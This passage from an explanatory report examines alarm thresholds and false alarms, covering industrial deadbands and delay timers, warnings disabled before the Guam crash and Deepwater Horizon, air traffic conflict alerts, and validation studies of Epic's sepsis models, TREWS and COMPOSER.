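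Some experimental evidence supports controlling the rate at which alarms arrive. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues asked people to pick out target alarms from a stream of messages that arrived every one, four or eight seconds. The targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages. The rate of arrival affected how well people detected the targets, but the share of targets did not. Stanton and colleagues also warn that attempts to reduce alarms have been less successful than engineers expected, apparently because they deprive operators of information. An alarm that needs no action may still help an operator diagnose another.

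### Deadbands and delay timers

Many industrial alarms are brief or repetitive because a measurement fluctuates around the threshold. Engineers can suppress these alarms without raising the threshold by changing the rule for when an alarm starts or stops. The two most common methods are deadbands and delay timers. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) calculated how long each method takes to report a real fault.

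Even a plain threshold causes some delay, because readings vary during a fault and the first may fall below the threshold. Let *q* be the probability that a single reading during the fault exceeds the threshold. The alarm sounds on the first reading with probability *q*, one reading late with probability (1 − *q*)·*q*, two late with probability (1 − *q*)²·*q*, and so on, so the average delay is (1 − *q*)/*q* readings. A higher threshold makes *q* smaller and the delay longer. In an example from Adnan's thesis, where readings average 0 in normal running and 2 during a fault, the average delay is 0.19 readings with a threshold of 0, 2.24 with a threshold of 3 and almost 14 with a threshold of 5.

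A deadband uses one limit to start the alarm and a lower one to stop it. If an alarm starts above 100°C and stops only below 95°C, successive readings of 101, 99, 101, 98 and 101 produce one alarm. Without the deadband, they would produce three.

A deadband delays an alarm when an engineer creates it by raising the starting limit. If the starting limit stays where it is, lowering the stopping limit cannot make the alarm start later. Adnan and colleagues describe deadbands as a source of delay, but in their example, with a starting limit of 1.5, their formula gives an average delay of 0.65 readings with a deadband of 1 and 0.08 with a deadband of 4.

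That improvement is misleading. With a deadband of 4, a false alarm that starts in normal running hardly ever stops, because readings seldom drop far enough to clear it. By the same formulas, the alarm would be on about 91% of the time when nothing was wrong. It "detects" a fault quickly because it is usually sounding already, so an operator would learn nothing from it.

**Delay timers.** A delay timer waits for several consecutive readings above the threshold before it starts the alarm. It can also wait for several consecutive readings below the threshold before it stops. With a four-reading timer:

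1. The first reading above the threshold starts a count but no alarm.
2. A second and third consecutive reading above it continue the count.
3. A fourth starts the alarm.
4. If any reading before the fourth falls below the threshold, the count returns to zero.

A four-reading timer therefore adds at least three readings of delay when the count starts from zero. The average delay is longer because some readings during a fault fall below the threshold and restart the count. Adnan and colleagues calculated the effect in a similar example with a threshold of 0.67 and less scatter in the faulty readings.

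| Consecutive readings required | Share of normal running with a false alarm on | Average delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.89 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.04 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.66 |

An engineer who wanted false alarms at most 4% of the time and an average delay of at most six readings would have to choose the four-reading timer. A delay of five readings lasts five seconds if the sensor reports every second, but five minutes if it reports every minute, which could be most of the time the operator has to respond.

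Raising the threshold to about 1.94, without a timer, would also reduce false alarms to 2.6% of normal running. The formulas give an average delay of only 0.9 readings, much shorter than the timer's. But about 48% of readings during a fault would fall below the threshold, so the alarm would keep switching on and off. The four-reading timer would keep the alarm on for about 97% of a long fault. The timer is better if operators need a steady signal and can wait for it, but when the first seconds matter most, they are better served by the higher threshold.

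These calculations assume that each reading is independent of the last. Real temperatures and pressures drift, so one high reading often follows another, and a timer will remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests. Results from hospital monitors are still encouraging. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care study in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In another study, a five-second delay would have cut the 316,688 alarms from trauma patients by 49%.

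A delay timer holds back the first alarm, so it will miss any fault that ends before the timer runs out. The muting that hospitals use for sepsis alerts still lets an alert through when a patient first crosses the threshold, though it can hide a later deterioration.

### Warnings that had been switched off

People can also disable nuisance alarms. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 struck a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and the other pilots' failure to monitor and challenge him, but it also found a contributing cause on the ground.

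The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had installed a minimum safe altitude warning system on Guam, which uses radar to alert a controller when an aircraft is dangerously low. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but the FAA had inhibited it within 54 miles to stop nuisance alerts, so it worked only in the outermost mile. The board calculated that without the inhibition, the system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact, in time to warn the crew.

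A similar decision emerged after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the general alarm had been inhibited. Sensors still reported to the control panel but no longer automatically set off the rig-wide alarm, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that leaving a crew member to sound the alarm was deliberate and followed normal maritime practice.

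In both cases nuisance alarms led people to switch an alarm off for everyone, which students in laboratory studies of the cry-wolf effect could not do. A person who distrusts an alarm may still respond to an unusually worrying one, whereas an alarm that has been switched off cannot warn anyone. It also leaves no record of ignored alerts, so a manager who looked only at response rates could think the system was working well.

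The pressure to inhibit altitude warnings probably continued after the Guam accident. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 91% of these warnings at en route facilities, which control aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts. The EEMUA guide accepts that operators sometimes need to suppress an alarm, and covers how to display suppressed alarms so that others can see which ones they are.

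### Conflict alerts at five air traffic facilities

Air traffic controllers also receive conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules allow. In an FAA study, Friedman-Berg and colleagues put the nuisance rate for en route conflict alerts at 62%. Some investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for collisions between aircraft, and controllers seem likely to experience it.

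Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They classified each alert as true or false, then checked whether and how quickly an aircraft's path changed, which they counted as a controller response. They also recorded whether the two aircraft lost separation, meaning they came closer than the permitted minimum.

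Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), has slightly different totals, with 495 alerts and 45% of them false. Its hypothesis was that a cry-wolf effect would appear.

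One likely reason for the absence of a cry-wolf effect is that controllers could see the traffic themselves. Their main job is to watch a radar display and predict conflicts, so they could judge an alert against evidence they were already following. This agrees with the chemical plant experiments, in which the effect almost disappeared once students could check whether an alarm was true. Checking was even easier for controllers because it was part of their normal work.

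Many false alerts were also near misses. If two aircraft pass just outside the minimum distance, the alert is false by definition, but the controller can see why it appeared and may welcome it. The controller then has little reason to think the system is broken. A nurse has no such reason to trust a hospital monitor that reports a stopped heart because a wire came loose.

False alerts were also much less common at the five facilities than in many of the studies where people stopped responding. About 53% of the conflict alerts were true, compared with 11% of the heart rhythm alarms checked in San Francisco. The air traffic result therefore does not show that controllers would tolerate false alerts however common they were. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in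 West African upper airspace to be false. Technical problems contributed to those alerts, so controllers would have had less reason to see them as near misses.

Controllers anticipated conflicts, which makes the finding harder to interpret. A controller who turns an aircraft before the alert appears is not responding to it, and would have done the same if every earlier alert had been false. Such cases show that controllers were doing their job well, but reveal little about whether they trusted the system. The best test would use only conflicts the controller had not noticed, which are also the ones where the alert is most needed. These conflicts are hard to identify from radar tracks and are probably rare.

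The comparison between facilities is also weak evidence. With only five facilities, the correlation between false alert rates and controllers' responses would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate cry-wolf effect. The facilities may also have differed in traffic, staffing and experience. If those with the most false alerts also had the most skilled controllers, this could have hidden an effect.

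Even with these weaknesses, the study has an advantage over the FAA's estimates of nuisance alerts, because Wickens and colleagues recorded whether each alert was true separately from how the controller responded. Friedman-Berg and colleagues based the FAA's estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. That would hide the behaviour that a study of the cry-wolf effect is meant to find.

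### What accident reports can and cannot establish

One well-documented accident is enough to show that a particular kind of failure can happen. The Milford Haven investigation showed that a flood of alarms can hide a fault from operators who are trying to find it, and the Guam investigation showed that nuisance alerts can lead an agency to disable a warning that would have sounded before a crash. Short experiments with students could not have shown either of these, because they involve neither plant-wide emergencies nor managers with the power to disable alarms.

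Accident reports can at best give the share of accidents in which people ignored or disabled an alarm. A designer choosing a threshold needs to know the share of ignored alarms that lead to accidents, which cannot be worked out from these reports because they don't show how often people ignore alarms without harm.

The survey of industrial plants gives a rough idea of how common harmless alarm floods are. The 275 alarms in ten minutes at Milford Haven correspond to 1,650 an hour, which is between the peaks for the surveyed oil and gas plants (1,320) and power plants (2,100). Floods on this scale were therefore known to happen in plants, and few of them can have ended in an explosion. Longford's 300 to 400 alarms on an ordinary day were less than half the surveyed oil and gas average of about 860.

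Adnan describes six major accidents to show why alarm design matters, but these also do not settle whether alarms are too frequent or too rare. Operators at Milford Haven and at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant received far too many alarms. But at the Buncefield oil depot and BP's Texas City refinery, both in 2005, alarms failed to indicate that a vessel was overfilling. At a Phillips plant in Texas in 1989, there was no alarm to detect that a valve was open when the control room switch was set to closed. A crew member on Deepwater Horizon had described an alarm inhibited because of false alarms, yet after the accident a national commission recommended more automated alarms for drillers.

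These reports are also written with hindsight. An investigator knows which alarm mattered and can trace it through the log, but the operators had to pick it out from hundreds. Ignoring an alarm can therefore look careless even when the operators could only keep working by ignoring most of them. Fewer alarms might not have prevented a given accident, since the operators would still have had to diagnose the fault and act in time.

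Records of routine operations avoid the selection problem because researchers can sample alerts regardless of outcome, but disasters are too rare to appear in them. The air traffic study included roughly 260 true alerts. If controllers failed to act on one true alert in 10,000 and a collision followed, a sample that size would have less than a 3% chance of including such a case.

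## Sepsis alerts: what validation studies show about thresholds

Sepsis is more common than mid-air collisions, so researchers can study thousands of cases. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and its early signs are hard to tell from those of other illnesses. Researchers have tested Epic's two sepsis models on more than a million hospital visits.

### How scores become alerts

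Version 2 calculates a score every 15 minutes from data such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. Each hospital decides what happens when a score passes the threshold. Aquino describes in *CAP Today* a hospital that set the threshold at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. The hospital's pop-up asks the clinician to open a list of sepsis orders. The clinician can instead record that the symptoms don't fit, that the patient needs further assessment or that treatment has already started.

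A hospital also needs a rule for repeated alerts. If every score above the threshold produced an alert, staff would receive 96 alerts for a patient who stayed above it for a whole day. Hospitals can limit alerts to one per patient or per day, or mute further alerts for some hours. The same model and threshold can have very different precision depending on how researchers count these repeats.

### The first Epic model

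Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Researchers in Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

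At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 18% of the hospitalizations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12% for this test. The false alarm rate was 17%, so the model was only about twice as likely to alert for a patient with sepsis as for one without. These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for version 2 in the Boston hospitals.

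Epic's own figures differed from 0.63 partly because Epic defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and less useful to hospitals and patients.

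In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. It also said the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

This reply explains some of the false alarms but not the poor overall result. A higher threshold would have reduced sensitivity below 33%, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, and a Michigan hospital committee had chosen it for real alerts.

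### The same threshold during the pandemic

A threshold that produces a tolerable number of alerts one month may produce too many the next. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts the first model would give at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

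The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as they cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, because the share of patients with an alert increased from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

The patients who remained were sicker on average, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. Nurses had to deal with the alerts either way, and a hospital that had set its threshold to suit its staffing in January would have needed to revisit it by April.

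### Version 2 and its thresholds

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. When Patel and colleagues reported a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first version, Epic replied that most of the studies in their review covered its older products. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes the company as saying that the current sepsis model was built to handle differences between hospitals.

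The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues supports the claim that version 2 is better. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits and admissions, at four health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first model at the same sites. At 60% sensitivity, the precision of alerts was 13–26% with version 2 and 7–14% with the first model.

But the score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37. The table's "number needed to evaluate" is the number of alerts staff must check to find one true case. In the last three rows, every score above the threshold counts as an alert.

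| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate per encounter | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Precision for sepsis within 4 hours (number needed to evaluate) | 2% (69) | 2% (60) | 4% (24) | 2% (43) |
| Precision for sepsis within 12 hours (number needed to evaluate) | 3% (35) | 4% (26) | 5% (22) | 5% (21) |
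| Precision for sepsis at any later time in the stay (number needed to evaluate) | 13% (8) | 26% (4) | 14% (7) | 24% (4) |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would catch more than 60% at Michigan's threshold of 14 but have more false alarms. One reason the thresholds don't transfer is that the score is not a probability, so 30 does not mean a 30% risk. Each health system had also retrained the model on its own records, which can change what a given score means.

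The patients differed too. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, where patients are often more complicated. The first model's performance also varied between hospitals in a nine-hospital study, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

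The 60% sensitivity is also higher than staff would see in practice. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as missed, sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

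### Thresholds within one hospital system

A single threshold can also work differently for different patients in the same hospitals. In the Boston data, Tuttle and colleagues found that a threshold of 25 caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Among patients over 69, it caught 67%, with a false alarm rate of 32%. Some difference is reasonable because sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, and under the rule for the best threshold, weaker evidence is enough for an alert when an event is more common. Even so, a nurse on a ward for older patients would see far more false alarms than one who looks after young adults.

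The model's performance also varies with the patient's location in the hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

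Their results also depended on the definition of sepsis. The same 198,494 encounters contained 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, but 3,881 under the CDC's definition and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality rules. The AUROC was highest for the Medicare definition (0.94, compared with 0.89 for Sepsis-3), but precision was lower because there were fewer cases.

Dutta and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarm rate. For Sepsis-3 it was 9, which gave a sensitivity of 82%, a false alarm rate of 19% and a precision of 11%. This method gives the two rates roughly equal weight, even though patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 33 to 1. By the rule for the best threshold, that weighting makes sense only if a miss does about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm.

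### Counting patients or predictions

Tuttle and colleagues calculated the precision of version 2 in two ways, using the same patients, scores and threshold. Counting each hospitalization once gave the 14.5% mentioned earlier, or about six false alerts for every true one. Counting individual predictions gave about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC was 0.86 by hospitalization and 0.62 by prediction.

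For the per-patient count, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the entire stay if the patient never developed sepsis. For the per-prediction count, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, every hour starting two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

Suppose one patient's score is above the threshold at every hourly check from hour 2 until sepsis begins at hour 40. Another patient has a high score for ten checks but never develops sepsis. Counting patients gives one true alert and one false alert, a precision of 50%. Counting predictions gives 48 alerts, of which only the first patient's last eight are true, so precision is 17%. The first patient's other 30 alerts came too early to count as correct, but they don't affect the per-patient figure.

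The difference in length of stay also makes the per-patient results look better. In the Boston study, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. Many patients without sepsis therefore went home before the model had much time to give a false alarm.

The ratio of 24 to 1 can differ from the ratio of useless to useful pop-ups that staff would see, because a hospital that limits repeats would show fewer alerts. A nurse who has just checked a patient can also dismiss the next alert quickly. The per-prediction figure better indicates whether an alert means that sepsis is about to begin, while the per-patient figure is more relevant to a doctor deciding whom to watch for the rest of the stay.

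The four-system results show the same contrast. At Michigan, staff would have to check 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours, but only eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

The AUROC fell much less in the other studies when researchers counted individual predictions instead of encounters. At Mass General Brigham, it was 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction for sepsis within eight hours. One reason may be that Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained model, while the Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated results separately for each hour after admission and averaged them. This removes any increase in AUROC that comes from giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins.

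The first model's results also varied with the time limit. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. Precision was 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and 31.4% for sepsis at any point during the visit or any hospital stay that followed. The larger figure is misleading because half of the alerts it counts as correct came after sepsis had begun.

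### How muting can hide a later warning

Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the alerts for a patient whose score stayed high all day from 96 to three. But muting left precision low in the four-system study. More seriously, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

They suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alarms earlier in their stay, and that these alarms silence the later, more useful ones. For example:

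1. At 10:00 a patient's score crosses the threshold. A nurse finds no sign of infection, and the software mutes further alerts until 18:00.
2. By noon the score has fallen. At 14:00 the patient starts to get worse and the score crosses the threshold again, but no alert appears.
3. At 18:00 the mute ends, and the score is still high enough to trigger an alert.
4. At 20:00 the patient meets the criteria for sepsis.

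Without the false alarm at 10:00, staff would have had six hours' warning instead of two. The nurse may also have become less worried about the patient after the first check.

An AUROC of 0.53 may exaggerate the harm, depending on how the researchers scored the muted hours. If an alert at 13:00 correctly warns of sepsis at 20:00, staff may not need another at 14:00. Counting the silence at 14:00 as a miss would understate how useful the model was to them.

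The two studies are compatible. Wong and colleagues examined the number of alerts and how many were true, while Tuttle and colleagues examined how well the remaining alerts separated patients who were about to develop sepsis from those who were not. A hospital that judged muting only by the fall in alerts would not notice the delayed warnings. It might prevent some of these delays by letting a large new rise in the score override the mute, but neither study tested this.

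### Alerts that follow clinicians' suspicion

A sepsis alert can be correct but come too late to help. Doctors often order tests or antibiotics before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. If the model behind the alert uses those orders, it may appear to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting that a doctor already suspects it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. They used the first Epic model, which included antibiotics among its inputs. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that treatment was under way, and recalculated the model's accuracy using only earlier scores. (Lactate is a substance that can build up in the blood during severe illness.)

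| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so alerts with a precision of 5% were no better than picking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. The AUROC fell most when the researchers used only scores from before a blood culture, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect infection.

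Copying doctors' suspicions probably explains only part of the decline, because there is also less information to work with earlier in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders by the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may be due to early prediction being harder.

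Epic responded to this study by saying that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A model with low accuracy can still help if staff respond well to its alerts.

An alert that repeats what a doctor already knows rarely changes a decision, but it still takes time to read. Validation studies usually count it as a true alert, so the precision they report can overstate how often an alert is useful. Such an alert may sometimes help, for instance by prompting a nurse to start antibiotics that a doctor has already ordered.

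The 2021 Michigan data give a rough idea of how many alerts might have been useful. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, including 183 patients who had sepsis but did not receive antibiotics before it began or within three hours afterwards. Epic said in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that the model was meant to find patients who were harder to recognise, and that it would probably have identified these 183, who might otherwise have been missed. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183, or eight for each flagged patient who had sepsis.

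The model was also worse at finding the patients who most needed an alert, those who did not receive timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. By calculation, the model flagged about 21% of the sepsis patients who did not receive timely antibiotics, compared with about 39% of those who did.

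Version 2 appears to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC remained 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they excluded scores generated after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, although a summary measure of precision improved.

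An alert that fires a few hours before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis may still come after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the Boston study, version 2's median lead over that definition was two hours. Clinicians may spot sepsis sooner in a short case summary than on a busy ward, so the survey probably overstates how early they act in practice.

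The definition also makes it hard to test the model on the cases where it could help most. Researchers count a patient as having Sepsis-3 only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated the infection, they record the patient as not having sepsis and count a correct alert as a false alarm.

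## Sepsis alerts: responses, deaths and trials

A sepsis alert can help only if someone acts on it, and tests on stored records cannot show whether anyone would. The evidence on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is unusually detailed because clinicians can record in the system whether they think a flagged patient has sepsis. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area used it between April 2018 and March 2020.

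### How clinicians responded to TREWS

Before each hospital switched the alerts on, the developers chose a threshold that would have caught 80% of sepsis cases in that hospital's past records. Over the two years, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). It flagged 82% of the 9,805 encounters that researchers later classified as sepsis. About 25% of flagged encounters were true cases. Version 2 of the Epic model had roughly the same precision at Oregon and Emory but flagged only 60% of sepsis cases. The studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is approximate.

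Clinicians evaluated 89% of the flagged encounters, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. By calculation, they confirmed 71% of the true alerts and about 25% of the false ones. Their check was less accurate than the one in the earlier worked example, but it doubled precision, from 25% among flagged encounters to 51% among confirmed ones.

Clinicians did not confirm 29% of the true alerts they evaluated. Some of those patients may not yet have had sepsis when the clinician looked. But clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when a patient with sepsis lacked its key symptoms, was younger or was severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night. Clinicians tended to reject alerts when the signs were not obvious, which is when an alert has most to add.

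Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous day. This fits alert fatigue better than a heavier workload, because a high number of admissions had no clear effect.

However, clinicians who had recently responded to an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one in time. If exposure alone dulled attention, we would expect the opposite. Recent responders may have already liked the system, so this doesn't show that practice improves responses.

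### Where the 13% figure comes from

Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health, said in a talk that the Epic sepsis model had fired over 140,000 times across the health system in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 times a day, and that staff had acknowledged only 13% of the alerts. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) summarises the talk. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), which contrasts the Epic model with TREWS, reports the same percentage for one major health system in 2023. It cites a comparison of early-warning scores by Edelson and colleagues, a less direct source than Johnson's talk.

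AgileMD has a commercial interest in the comparison because Yale had replaced its earlier tools with AgileMD's product, eCART, which looks for patients who are getting worse for any reason. Edelson, who also spoke at the webinar, co-founded the company. The 13% figure may well be right, but the recap does not include a definition of an acknowledgement.

The figure is also hard to compare with the 89% for TREWS, because it is a share of alerts and the TREWS figure is a share of encounters. If a patient set off seven alerts and a nurse acknowledged one, the rate would be 14% by alert but 100% by patient. Johnson's figure for eCART is also a share of patients (nurses completed an assessment for over 90% of those with raised scores). Yale's staff probably responded less often to the Epic alerts, but the gap may be much smaller than these percentages suggest.

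Some unacknowledged alerts may also have given staff no new information. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* describes a customised Epic alert for 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. For 22% of them, the alert fired after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Overall, the alert did not shorten the time to an antibiotic order.

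### Deaths after confirmed and unconfirmed TREWS alerts

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of working AI systems, including the main study of TREWS and deaths, by Adams and colleagues (2022). Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, comparing those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly. In the same hospitals, prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order about 1.9 hours sooner.

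Earlier antibiotics are a plausible reason for fewer deaths. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and whatever influenced those decisions could also have affected who survived. Suppose TREWS had no effect and flagged 200 patients with sepsis. Half have an obvious infection and a 10% risk of death, and half have a confusing mix of illnesses and a 20% risk. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, 13.3% of the promptly confirmed patients will die, compared with 17.5% of the others. This difference of 4.2 percentage points comes entirely from which patients clinicians promptly confirmed.

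Adams and colleagues adjusted for measured differences of this kind, but hospital records seldom capture everything that makes a case confusing, so some bias probably remains. The evidence that clinicians dismissed more alerts for severely ill patients suggests that the bias would favour TREWS. Prompt confirmation may also reflect a well-staffed shift, when patients would do better with or without an alert.

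Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it estimates the benefit of responding promptly to a TREWS alert, not the number of lives a hospital would save by installing the system.

### How COMPOSER withholds an uncertain prediction

COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, has a second reason to stay silent besides a low score. It produces no prediction for a patient who is too unlike those it learned from. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe the process:

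1. The software converts the patient's measurements, and when staff took them, into a compact numerical summary.
2. It compares the summary with stored examples of patients who had sepsis and patients who did not.
3. If the summary is not similar enough to either group, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and stops.
4. Otherwise it calculates a risk score, and an alert fires if the score passes the threshold.

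The comparison in steps 2 and 3 uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging how well a new case fits earlier ones. Missing laboratory results, faulty data or an unusual illness can make a case indeterminate.

COMPOSER is therefore an alarm with a confidence gate. Unlike a higher threshold, the gate can remove a case that would have scored very high, if the model has little basis for that score.

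Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on more than six million prediction windows, each a point at which it could score a patient. The model labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with sepsis. This gate delayed some warnings but rarely ruled one out altogether, since in a typical group of patients only about 1% of those with sepsis had every relevant window labelled indeterminate.

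At a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care. Its precision was only slightly higher, at 13.4% compared with 13.0% in the emergency department and 24.3% compared with 23.0% in intensive care. If these figures count the same alarms, true alarms must have fallen almost as steeply as false ones, perhaps because COMPOSER gave fewer repeat alarms. Nurses would then have had far fewer interruptions but little more reason to believe each alarm. The gate may not account for the whole reduction, because the two models differed in other ways.

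Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should handle an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by the reason for the label, so that a patient with too little data might get more laboratory tests. Unless the system marks a case as indeterminate, a nurse who sees no alert cannot tell whether the model rated the patient low-risk or could not classify the patient.

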